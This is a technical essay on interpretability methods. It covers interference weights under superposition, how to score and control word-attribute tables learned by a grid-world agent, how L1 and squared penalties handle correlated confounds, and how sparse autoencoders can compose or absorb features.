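A feature is any property that a network represents, such as a text being in Hebrew. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly examine how this overlap affects the connections between features.

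*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, defines the "virtual weight" between two features as the number obtained by projecting a weight matrix onto their two directions. When these directions overlap with those of other features, the number combines a connection the network needs with one that exists only because of the overlap. Olah and colleagues call the second kind interference weights.

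Their simplest network has to reproduce 100 input numbers after squeezing them into 20 dimensions. Each input is active only 2% of the time. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is a 20-dimensional embedding of one input, so WᵀW is a table of dot products between embeddings, much like the table of words and attributes. The correct answer is obvious: each input should be connected to itself and to nothing else.

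Olah and colleagues separate interference from real weights in two ways. The first is to subtract from the actual weights the ideal ones, which the network would have if it had room for every feature, and count the remainder as interference. The second is to set a single entry of the table to zero and measure the change in the loss. The entry was useful if the loss rises, and interference if it doesn't. The two definitions can conflict. For example, if a useful weight is smaller than its ideal value, the first definition counts the shortfall as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful.

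They then trained the network again from a different random start and compared the two tables entry by entry. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a version trained longer, the interference weights became more regular but still did not match between runs.

This suggests that when no truth table is available, we can train the network several times and trust only the entries that recur. This test should work against false links that arise by chance from crowding. It is much weaker against *confounded correlations*, where the network links a word to an attribute it does not mean because the two occur together in the training data. If many of the boxes that an agent has to find are blue, training pushes every run towards linking "box" with blue, so the false link may recur as reliably as a true one.

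Olah and colleagues show that ignoring small entries, though simpler, can fail. They built a second network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depended on a small set of inputs rather than just one. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. They had seen the same overlap in a small language model, in the weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text.

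Removing entries one at a time avoids the need for a threshold. This takes too long in a large model, because the number of entries is the square of the number of features, but it is practical for the grid-world agent, which would need only 81 removals.

Olah and colleagues also tried substitutes that need less computation, such as adjusting each weight according to how active the two features are on real data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the results of one such correction, TWERA, depend on the dataset used to measure the activity, so they no longer reflect the weights alone.

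The evidence so far comes almost entirely from toy networks, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note as preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. The basic pattern has held up in one replication, at Stanford, where Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the second network in *Matryoshka Attribution*, although they had to keep one of its two weight matrices fixed. They found that methods that use data to learn which entries matter did far better than the substitutes that need less computation. When they kept only the entries that their own method ranked highest, the loss was lower than with the complete table, as one would expect if some of the discarded entries were harmful. Researchers have also begun to look beyond toy networks, in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

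Interference can also help, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features often occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the correct output. By the same reasoning, if most red objects in training were boxes, a link between "red" and boxes would often help an agent find its goal. Removing the link would raise the training loss, so the entry would count as a real weight, even though "red" doesn't mean box. Deciding whether a link is correct, and not just useful on the training data, therefore requires a truth table.

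### Scoring the table

The truth table for the grid world pairs nine words with nine attributes, and a score should measure how closely the 81 cosines agree with it.

*Row-maximum accuracy* is the share of words whose highest cosine is with the right attribute. It is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on the overall size of the entries. But it treats a narrow win like a clear one, so it needs a second measure beside it. The *margin* of a word is its cosine with the right attribute minus its highest cosine with any wrong attribute. Here are three made-up rows:

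| Word | Cosine with the right attribute | Highest cosine with a wrong attribute | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.95 | 0.08 (box) | 0.87 |
| "blue" | 0.70 | 0.62 (box) | 0.08 |
| "box" | 0.55 | 0.60 (blue) | −0.05 |

Two of the three words have their maximum in the right place, although "blue" only barely does. The average margin of 0.30 looks respectable despite the mistake with "box", so it is better to report the smallest margin as well.

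Both measures miss large negative entries. Suppose the table is perfect except for a cosine of −0.6 between "box" and blue. Every word still has its maximum in the right place, and every margin is still 1. But when the instruction is to go to the blue box, the goal finder adds the cosines for the colour blue and gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With section 2's values of α = 10 and β = −5, the colour contributes σ(−1), or 0.27, instead of 0.993, so the agent would give a poor score to the object it should go to. Reporting the wrong entry with the largest absolute value would catch this.

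Row-maximum accuracy doesn't apply to words such as "go" and "the", which have no correct attribute. For their rows, one can again report the largest absolute value. These rows still matter because a link between "the" and grey would raise the scores of grey objects in half of all instructions.

### What chance would give

There are 9! = 362,880 ways to match nine words with nine attributes one to one, and only one is completely correct. If the network already separates colours from object types, only 6! × 3! = 4,320 of these remain possible. The smaller number is usually the fairer comparison, because every instruction in the grid world contains one colour word and one object word, so a network could learn the two groups from the instructions alone, without learning what any word means.

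Row maxima need not form a one-to-one matching, since two words can have their highest cosine with the same attribute. If each word's attribute were chosen independently and at random, the chance of getting all nine right would be 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million. On average, one of the nine would be right, or two if each attribute were chosen only from the word's own group.

Beating chance is a weak standard. A random one-to-one matching of nine words gets five or more right about once in 270 tries, so an agent with five correct words would pass a conventional significance test (p ≈ 0.004) despite getting the other four wrong. For the correspondence claim, the number of errors and the size of the margins matter more than the p-value.

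### Reporting each run

Researchers usually train a network several times from different random starts. They can average the tables and score the result, or score each table and report every score. They can see whether some runs failed only if they score the tables separately.

Suppose eight runs out of ten produce a perfect table and the other two swap red and blue. In the average table, "red" has a cosine of 0.8 with the colour red and 0.2 with blue. The highest value in every row is still correct and exceeds the next highest by at least 0.6, although two of the ten agents would go to the wrong colour. The interquartile mean, which Spilsbury and Ilin used, would make the table look perfect.

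An average over runs can look clean when no single run is. If each of ten runs has one stray link of 0.5, each in a different place, the average table contains ten entries of 0.05 that few readers would notice. Averaging also shrinks the random leftovers from crowding. Their typical size in 32 dimensions is 0.14, and averaging 100 independent runs reduces it to about 0.014, although each agent still computes with its own full-sized leftovers.

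A better report would give the row-maximum accuracy and the smallest margin for each run, and the number of runs in which all nine words were right. The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If a quarter of training runs failed, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing ten successes in a row. Checkpoints from one run can't substitute for more runs, because they share the same random start.

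### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

The calculations above assume that every matching is equally likely if the network has learned nothing. Real embeddings may violate this assumption. For example, colour words might cluster, so that their rows resemble one another. Controls address this by applying the same score to cases where a genuine match is impossible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of networks needs such controls routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends running the full analysis on a number *B* of control cases and calculating

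p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A shuffled-label control for the grid world would keep the cosines and shuffle the truth table, so that blue might count as the right answer for "red" and green for "blue". The score could be the average cosine of the pairs marked as correct. Shuffling colours only among colours, and types only among types, tests whether the network matches each colour word to the right colour. A computer can score all 4,320 arrangements, so there is no need for a random sample.

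A second control is to rotate only the attribute embeddings, by a random amount. Rotating both tables of embeddings the same way would change nothing, but rotating only this one removes the attributes' alignment with the words while preserving the relations among the attributes, including any clusters. The real table should score well above almost all the rotated versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among the controls that need little compute and no retraining.

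The third control is an untrained network with the same design. The grid-world agent passes this control easily, because the embeddings of words and attributes start as unrelated random numbers, so about one word in nine would match by chance. The control still helps catch mistakes in the scoring program and shows how large the stray entries were before training.

Untrained networks can do surprisingly well in other settings. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are small additional networks that break a model's activations down into features that a person might be able to interpret. A separate language model described each feature, and the researchers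 measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomized versions scored lower. A further control gave each token (a word or word piece) a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network can apparently produce features that are easy to describe as long as each token always has the same embedding, because the text itself has so much structure.

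Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features from the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The usual score did not reflect this difference, and they do not conclude that the autoencoders found nothing of value in the trained models. Their experiments concern activations, not weights, so they are not evidence against the grid-world results, but they do show that a high score should be compared with the score from an untrained network.

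*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar evidence from BERT, an earlier language model. Researchers used simple classifiers to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than the copies.

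Comparing learned weights with a known truth table can expose failures that indirect scores miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and used cosine similarity to find the closest learned match for each one. In their more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variance. On real language models, where nobody knows the true features, autoencoders with components fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In the grid world, a researcher can check every entry because the designers decided what each word means.

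These controls show whether training produced the match, but they cannot detect a confounded correlation. An agent that learned nine correct links and one wrong one, between "box" and blue, from its training data would still easily outscore every shuffled, rotated or untrained control. The problem would be visible only in the individual wrong entries, and removing them requires changing the training.

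## How a sparsity penalty separates a word's attribute from its confounds

The grid-world agent's training goals favored linking "box" to blue, and the sparsity penalty discourages such links. How the attributes are correlated determines whether the penalty removes the false link and keeps the true one, and the grid world is an easy case.

### Where the confounds come from

Spilsbury and Ilin don't report how strongly colours and types were correlated in their training instructions, so the calculation here uses their split.

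The split leaves 12 combinations of colour and type for training, with equal numbers of demonstrations. Two of the 12 are blue, four are boxes, and one is both. If colour and type were unrelated, the share of blue boxes would be 2/12 × 4/12 = 1/18. The actual share is 1/12. Dividing the difference by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ(blue, box) = (1/12 − 1/18) / √(1/6 × 5/6 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ +0.16

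No training instruction asks for a blue key, so the actual share there is zero:

ρ(blue, key) = (0 − 1/18) / √(1/6 × 5/6 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ −0.32

Every colour follows this pattern, with a correlation of +0.16 for each of its two training types and −0.32 for the held-out one. If all 18 combinations were in training, these correlations would all be zero, so they come entirely from holding some combinations out.

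Spilsbury and Ilin name two stray links, from "box" to blue and from "box" to yellow, and both correspond to over-represented pairs. But 12 of the 18 pairs are over-represented, so two picked at random would both be over-represented about 43% of the time.

The negative correlation is twice as large and could do more damage. Whenever a training instruction contains "key", the goal is not blue, so treating "key" as evidence against blue doesn't hurt the agent in training. It does harm only when someone asks for a blue key. With section 2's made-up values of α = 10 and β = −5, a cosine of −0.5 between "key" and blue would cut the colour's contribution to the score of a blue key from 0.993 to 0.5. Spilsbury and Ilin don't discuss negative entries, but such links could partly explain why their design without the penalty did worse on held-out combinations.

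### One true attribute and one confound

The penalty's effect is easiest to see in linear regression. Suppose we use the goal object's attributes to predict whether the instruction contains "box". Each attribute gets a coefficient, which corresponds to an entry in the agent's table. Statisticians call linear regression with an L1 penalty the *lasso*.

Let x₁ be the true attribute and x₂ the confound, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. The word depends only on x₁, so the quantity to predict is x₁ itself. With unlimited data, the lasso chooses b₁ and b₂ to minimise

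½ E[(x₁ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)²] + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|)

where E is the average over the data and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

If b₂ is zero, the expression reduces to ½(1 − b₁)² + λb₁ for positive b₁, which is smallest at b₁ = 1 − λ. The penalty has shrunk the true coefficient and left part of the word, λx₁, unexplained, and the confound could help to explain it. Raising b₂ from zero to a tiny amount ε lowers the error term by about λρε, because x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁, but it adds λε to the penalty. As long as ρ is below 1, the penalty rises by more than the error term falls. The same argument covers negative correlations, and because the whole expression is convex (bowl-shaped), no other solution is better. The answer is (1 − λ, 0) for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

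A squared penalty, (λ/2)(b₁² + b₂²), behaves differently. Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations,

(1 + λ)b₁ + ρb₂ = 1 and ρb₁ + (1 + λ)b₂ = ρ

and solving them leaves the confound with

b₂ = ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

which is zero only if ρ or λ is zero. A squared penalty costs almost nothing for a very small coefficient and a lot for a large one, so it pays to move some of the weight from the true attribute to the confound. Under L1, the first sliver of a false link costs as much as any later one.

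The table compares the two penalties for λ = 0.2, with the coefficient of the true attribute first in each pair.

| Correlation ρ | L1 penalty | Squared (L2) penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.78 and 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.29 |
| 1 | any split of 0.80 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

Ordinary regression with no penalty would also find the right answer, (1, 0), for any ρ between −1 and 1, because this example has unlimited data and no noise. L1 helps when the data are limited. Without a penalty, chance patterns in the data almost always give the confound a non-zero coefficient, which gets larger as ρ approaches 1. The lasso keeps that coefficient at exactly zero if the chance patterns are smaller than λ(1 − |ρ|). This threshold is 0.84λ when ρ is 0.16, as in the grid world, but only 0.1λ when ρ is 0.9.

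The result extends to any number of confounds if the word has a single true attribute. Zhao and Yu (2006) proved in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* that the lasso then finds this attribute, given enough data and a suitable λ, if the attribute's correlations with the others are bounded away from 1 and −1. Across the 12 training combinations, the strongest correlation between any two of the nine attributes is −0.5, between two types of object. The lasso can therefore find the right attribute for all nine words in the regression version of the task.

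### Attributes that never come apart

Suppose that every box in the training instructions had been blue, and every blue object had been a box. The correlation between the shape and the colour would be 1, and any two non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 − λ would fit the data equally well and incur the same penalty, whether they linked "box" to the shape, to the colour or equally to both.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved this for identical predictors in general and showed that a strictly convex penalty, such as the squared penalty, always divides the weight equally between them. The equal division is predictable but no closer to the truth, because nothing in the data separates the two attributes. Only new data, such as a red box, could separate them.

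Ties can be harder to spot than this. In an example with ten predictors and five observations from Tibshirani (2012), *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, two algorithms found different solutions to the same problem. One gave the fourth predictor a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero. All solutions to a lasso problem make the same predictions on the training data, so we can't use those predictions to choose between them. Tibshirani shows that such ties have probability zero if the predictors vary continuously, but they can occur with discrete predictors, such as the grid world's integer-coded attributes. In regression, at least, one can calculate the range of each coefficient across all the solutions and so find which predictors have non-zero coefficients in every solution.

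When two predictors are highly but not perfectly correlated, the solution is usually unique, but small changes in the data can alter it. Zou and Hastie observe that the lasso tends to keep one predictor from such a group and that the choice is arbitrary. They considered this a defect because a biologist studying genes would want the whole group. Their elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty so that correlated predictors enter or leave the model together. For word meanings, this grouping is helpful if the correlated attributes all belong to the word, but harmful if one of them is a confound.

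### A word with two true attributes

In a hypothetical version of the grid world that also has tastes and sizes, "lemon" depends equally on two attributes, yellow and sour, which are independent of each other. The word does not depend on a third attribute, small, but small has a correlation of 0.6 with both yellow and sour.

With *small* left out, the lasso shrinks both true coefficients to 1 − λ, which leaves λ(*yellow* + *sour*) unexplained. *Small* has a correlation of 0.6 with each of these attributes. Giving it a tiny coefficient ε therefore lowers the error term by about (0.6 + 0.6)λε = 1.2λε and raises the penalty by λε, so the lasso includes the false attribute. Either correlation alone would lower the error term by only about 0.6λε, which is too little to offset the penalty.

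Solving the equations for all three coefficients gives the following results:

| λ | Yellow | Sour | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

A stronger penalty makes the result worse. At λ = 0.8 the row has a single, false link, because using one attribute in place of two incurs a smaller penalty.

Zhao and Yu call the requirement that fails here the *irrepresentable condition*. In their notation it is

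|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)| < 1

for every false attribute, where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the true attributes, C₂₁ those between the false attributes and the true ones, and sign(β) the sign of each true coefficient. If the true attributes are independent, as yellow and sour are, the left-hand side is just the sum of the false attribute's correlations with them, each with the sign of the true coefficient. Here it is 1.2. The signs matter: if "lemon" depended on being sour and on *not* being yellow, the correlations would cancel and the lasso would leave small out.

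They proved that the condition is sufficient and, apart from a technicality at the boundary, necessary for the lasso to find exactly the right set as the data grow. When it fails, neither more data nor a different λ helps. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, they built a false predictor from two true ones so that the sum was 4/3. As they relaxed the penalty, the false predictor entered first and never dropped out.

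Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to shrinkage. L1 reduces the coefficients of the true attributes too much, and a false attribute that resembles them compensates for part of the reduction. In the table, at λ = 0.2, *small* has a coefficient of 0.14 because L1 has cut the coefficients of *yellow* and *sour* to 0.71.

The false coefficient is small when λ is small, and it approaches zero as λ does. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) distinguishes estimating the coefficients accurately from identifying exactly which ones are not zero. In this example, a small λ comes close to the first aim but fails at the second. For a table of words and attributes, the margins from section 3 could look adequate at λ = 0.2 even though a count of non-zero entries would include a false one.

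The condition holds less often when a word has more true attributes. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 8 predictors and found that it always held with one true predictor, but only 34% of the time with four. With 32 predictors, half of them true, it held 1.3% of the time. Random matrices are not a model of language, but the condition may also fail for many nouns, because most are like "lemon" in having several true attributes, rather than one like "red", and those attributes are correlated in the world.

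It may also be wrong to expect a short list of attributes. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) makes this objection to sparse methods in genetics, where measurements are so noisy and closely correlated that it is often unrealistic to suppose that one small set of genes drives an outcome. The same problem would arise for a noun whose use depends slightly on each of dozens of correlated properties. A sparse row for that noun would be a simplification even if every remaining link were correct.

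One of several remedies for a failed condition is the adaptive lasso, which *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) uses. It first estimates each coefficient, then penalizes the weak ones more than the strong ones. If the first estimate for "small" were 0.05 and the penalty were inversely proportional to it, the penalty would be 20 times higher and "small" would drop out. The agent would train once without the penalty, then use the result to set a separate penalty for each entry. The method's weakness is that a stray link that is strong in the first round gets a light penalty in the second.

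Adding a squared penalty can help or hurt. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) worked out exactly when the penalty restores the condition, for true attributes that are uncorrelated with one another. It helps if the false attribute's links with different true attributes offset one another, leaving it with little overall relation to the outcome or one of the opposite sign. It fails if the covariance between the false attribute and the outcome is larger than λ. In the lemon example, this covariance is 1.2 and λ is 0.2, so the elastic net would not remove "small" from the list.

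### Attributes fused into objects

The penalty can also remove correct links. In the design that joined a cell's attributes into whole objects, the word "key" should have six links, one for each colour of key, but the penalty removes the links to the held-out blue and yellow keys.

Spilsbury and Ilin write that their penalty "assumes that no relationship exists between unseen pairs". Whether this is true depends on how the designers divided the world into columns. With separate attributes, the assumption is correct for the pairs that matter most. For example, the training goals never combine the word "key" with the colour blue, and "key" doesn't mean blue, so the penalty removes the negative link described above. The assumption is false with fused attributes, because the word "key" does apply to a blue key.

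Spilsbury and Ilin didn't test fused attributes without the penalty, so it's unclear how much of that design's failure on held-out combinations was due to the penalty. FiLM has no such penalty and also failed on them, which suggests that mixing the attributes can be enough to cause this failure.

### Where the comparison with regression stops

The guarantees above for linear regression do not carry over to the agent as theorems. The agent's penalty applies to cosines, which go through a sigmoid and are then multiplied together, so the loss is not convex and training can reach different solutions from different random starts.

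L1 regression always shrinks the true coefficient in the two-attribute case, but Spilsbury and Ilin found that the correct links were stronger with the penalty. This is probably partly because their heatmaps average over runs that disagreed. The geometry of cosines may also contribute, because the word's vector has a fixed length and removing a stray link therefore strengthens the correct one. Suppose the vectors for the shape box and the colour blue are at right angles, and the vector for the word "box" lies in the same plane. If its cosine with blue is 0.3, its cosine with the shape is 0.954, and the penalty is 1.254λ. Turning the word's vector to point straight at the shape changes the cosines to 0 and 1 and lowers the penalty to λ.

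The fixed length also limits words with several attributes. If the vectors for yellow and sour are at right angles, the squares of the cosines between "lemon" and each of them cannot add up to more than 1, so two equal cosines can be at most 0.71. The penalty for both links is then 1.41λ, compared with λ for a full link to only one attribute. An agent that needed both attributes to find lemons would have a reason to accept the larger penalty. The vectors for yellow and sour could also move closer together, which would let "lemon" match both better but give the word "yellow" a stray link to sour things.

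The truth table would need two marks in the row for "lemon", so the row's maximum would no longer be enough to score it. A natural replacement is the lowest cosine with a correct attribute minus the highest cosine with a wrong one.

Another difference is that the penalty doesn't apply to α. A larger α can make up for smaller cosines, so training could in principle reduce the whole penalty without hurting performance. Spilsbury and Ilin describe "an almost perfect correlation" between words and their attributes, so training doesn't seem to have reduced the penalty much in this way. Still, the possibility means that λ has no direct equivalent in the regression formulas.

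The comparison is still useful for judging the direction of the effects. An L1 penalty pushes even the smallest entries toward zero at a constant rate. Without it, training does little to remove a stray link once the agent's scores are good enough, because a sigmoid output of 0.99 leaves almost no error to reduce.

### How much of a clean table the penalty produces

A penalty that pushes entries towards zero will produce a table with many zeros, whatever the network has learned. A large enough λ would set every entry to zero, which would also remove every stray link. Spilsbury and Ilin used such a penalty in training, so the white space in their heatmap is weak evidence about the agent.

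The position of the surviving entries is much better evidence. There are about 261 billion ways to place nine links of equal size in a table of 81, and the penalty is the same for all of them, so it doesn't favour linking "red" to the colour red over linking it to keys. That information has to come from the demonstrations. The heatmap for the design without the penalty supports this, because it also shows the correct links, though they are weaker.

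The penalty can also decide between explanations that fit the data equally well. A harsher split might have only six training combinations: blue and yellow boxes, red and purple keys, and green and grey balls. An instruction would then contain "box" exactly when the goal was blue or yellow. A regression could explain the word perfectly with one link, to the shape, or with two, to the two colours. L1 selects the shape because the penalty is smaller for one link than for two.

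The penalty correctly links "box" to boxes. But if the language had a word that meant "blue or yellow", its training data would look exactly the same, and the penalty would wrongly link that word to boxes too. The method gets "box" right because it assumes that a word has as few attributes as possible, which the designers of the grid world's language guaranteed was true of "box".

Every way of learning from limited data favours some answers over others, and the agent's success on held-out combinations shows that the penalty's preference for sparse tables suited the task. The preference is therefore not a reason to reject the penalty. But a researcher can't present the table's sparseness as a discovery that words have single attributes, because the training method produced it.

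How often an entry survives across runs is further evidence. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) turned this idea into a general procedure that applies a selection method such as the lasso to many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables it selects in a large share of them. Under certain assumptions, the procedure limits the expected number of false selections. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended about 100 subsamples and a cutoff between 60% and 90%, and considered the exact cutoff unimportant.

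Spilsbury and Ilin ran each design 100 times, so they could have counted how many runs put each of the 81 entries above some small value. However, those runs differed in the amount of data and the random start, which is not quite the same as using random subsamples. They give 8 hours as the maximum for a run, so 100 new runs on random subsamples would take up to 800 hours of GPU time, a small part of the 24,000 they report for these experiments.

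As with repeated training runs, a variable with a high count was not selected by accident, but it may still be a confound. Nouraie and colleagues call such a selection "stable but wrong" and demonstrate it with 1,000 simulated variables. One had a strong effect, four had weak effects, and ten had no effect but were correlated with those five. Stability selection chose the ten confounds in 47% of the half-samples on average and the four weak variables in 56%, so no cutoff could reliably separate the two groups.

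The paper's own method adds random noise to the variables before each fit, which on average has the same effect as a squared penalty. At a moderate noise level, the confounds' average dropped to 9%. An elastic net without noise also excluded the confounds, so the squared penalty seems to have been responsible. The lemon example shows that this penalty would not work for every confound.

The grid world allows a more direct test because the researcher controls the confounds. Holding out blue boxes instead of blue keys would change the correlation between blue and box from +0.16 to −0.32. A link from "box" to blue that came from the split should then weaken or become negative, while a link from "box" to the shape should not change. Repeating the training with each of the three types held out in turn for every colour would give each false pair both positive and negative correlations. Entries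 that survived all three splits would be much stronger evidence than entries that survived 100 runs on one split.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The right λ depends on the purpose. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to software for penalized regression, distinguishes prediction from identifying the true model. Cross-validation, the usual method, tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts data left out of the fit. That value can be a poor choice for interpreting the coefficients. Zhao and Yu cite an earlier proof that, even when predictors are uncorrelated, the λ that gives the most accurate estimates doesn't reliably select the right predictors. Heavy shrinkage of the true links harms predictions much more than a few small false links do.

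A single λ also affects rare and common words unequally. In a regression that predicts whether a word occurs from a 0-or-1 attribute that matches it perfectly, the coefficient is 1 − λ/(f(1 − f)), or zero if that is negative, where *f* is the share of instructions that contain the word. With λ = 0.05, this gives 0.78 for "box", which occurs in a third of the training instructions, and 0.64 for "red", which occurs in a sixth. A word that occurred in 5% of them would have no link to its attribute. As Spilsbury and Ilin say, the penalty itself is not sensitive to imbalances in how often objects appear, but the training error it is weighed against is. This effect hardly matters in their small, balanced vocabulary, but it could erase much of the dictionary in natural language, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

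Plotting the table for a range of λ is more informative than showing it for one value, because it shows which links disappear first and whether the pattern depends on a lucky setting. But the links that last longest aren't reliably the true ones. In the lemon example, the links to yellow and sour both vanish at λ = 0.7, while the false link to small survives until λ reaches 1.2.

Researchers also need to choose λ without consulting the truth table. If they try twenty values and keep the one whose learned table best matches the truth table, that match no longer counts as a test. Similarly, the score on held-out combinations no longer counts as a test if they use it to choose λ. Spilsbury and Ilin avoided this problem when selecting checkpoints by using performance on familiar combinations, but they don't say how they chose λ.

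## Sparsity penalties in transformers and sparse autoencoders

The grid-world penalty applied to a table with one entry for each word-attribute pair. No one can write out that table for a language model, because no one has a complete list of the attributes the model represents. Researchers who want a sparse model, or a sparse description of one, therefore penalize something else.

| Target of the penalty | Does it change with the input? | Do researchers know the right answer? |
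|---|---|---|
| Links between words and attributes (grid world) | No | Yes |
| Activations of a sparse autoencoder | Yes | Only in toy models |
| All the weights of a transformer | No | No |
| Attention, by which one position in a text reads from another | Yes | Only for toy tasks such as addition |

### Composed features

A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, has two parts. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a list of numbers, usually much longer than the vector, in which most entries should be zero. Its decoder has one learned direction for each entry, and it rebuilds the vector by multiplying each direction by its entry and adding up the results. An entry and its direction together make a unit, and the hope is that each unit corresponds to a single feature. The standard L1 design minimises

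‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where *a* is the activation vector, *â* is the rebuilt version and *fᵢ*, which is never negative, is the strength of unit *i*. Training usually keeps every direction at length one. Otherwise the network could escape the penalty by combining tiny strengths with long directions.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that this penalty can favour a single unit for a common combination of features over a separate unit for each feature. Suppose a model represents the colour red and the shape square as two perpendicular vectors of length one. The activation vector for a red square is their sum, which has length √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with separate units for "red" and "square" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a "red square" unit along the diagonal can activate that unit alone at strength 1.41, for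 a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the autoencoder with the combined unit has the lower loss.

The grid-world penalty favours the opposite solution because it applies to links. With six colours and three shapes, the costs are as follows:

| | 9 separate features | 18 composed features |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations, per coloured shape | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Links between words and features | 9 | 36 |
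| Penalty on links, for the whole table | 9λ | 25.5λ |

The word "red" needs only one link if colours are separate features. If each object, such as a red square, is a single feature, "red" needs three links and "square" needs six. Each of the 36 links then has a cosine of 0.71, because an object's vector lies halfway between those for its colour and its shape. A penalty on links counts each entry in the table once, however often the network uses it, whereas a penalty on activations applies at every use. Extra units add nothing to the activation penalty until they are active.

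This comparison shows which solution incurs a smaller penalty in the grid world, but it does not show that the penalty produced that solution. Spilsbury and Ilin had separated colour from shape before training, and in the design that combined the two, the penalty did not separate them.

An autoencoder with only nine units cannot give each of 18 combinations its own unit, but it can still use units for a few common combinations and leave out rare features. Till's example has three units and three features: red, square and the rarer striped. The autoencoder could give each feature its own unit, or it could have units for "red", "square" and "red square" and none for stripes. The second solution lowers the loss by about 0.59λ for each red square and raises it by roughly 1 − λ whenever stripes occur, since it fails to reconstruct a feature of strength 1. With λ = 0.1, the second solution has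 the lower overall loss if red squares are more than about 15 times as common as stripes.

Anthropic's early autoencoders had separate units for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Anthropic's researchers suggested that such units might be coarse summaries of even finer features in the model. Till suspected that they are composed features instead. The model may have one feature for "the" and another for the topic, and the autoencoder combines them.

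It is debatable whether a composed unit is always a mistake. If every example has exactly one colour and one shape, always at equal strength, nothing in the data marks colour and shape as the real components. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out when the data do favour separate features. Someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", so they would save nothing over having "tree" and "sidewalk".

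They prove a general version of this for a model that builds each activation vector from at most *K* of its features, where the features occur in every combination and in varying proportions. Any other set of features needs at least *K* active at a time to describe some of the vectors exactly, and any set with fewer features than the model's needs at least 2*K*.

The theorem counts active features, whereas an L1 penalty adds up their strengths. For example, an object with redness 1 and squareness 0.5 can be represented by separate "red" and "square" units with a total strength of 1.5. A "red square" unit at 0.71 plus a "red" unit at 0.5 gives the same vector with a total of 1.21. An L1 penalty therefore favors learning the "red square" unit, but a limit on the number of active units does not, because both representations use two.

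### Feature absorption

The incentive to combine features is strongest when one never occurs without the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to its unit for "short" and leaving the "starts with S" unit inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. The resulting "starts with S" unit seems to have a clear meaning but stays inactive on some words that start with S, for no apparent reason.

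This example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One unit detected words starting with S fairly well (F1 score 0.81) but did not respond to "short", although the model could spell the word. The unit for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first unit's, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the "starts with S" component was removed from the unit, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

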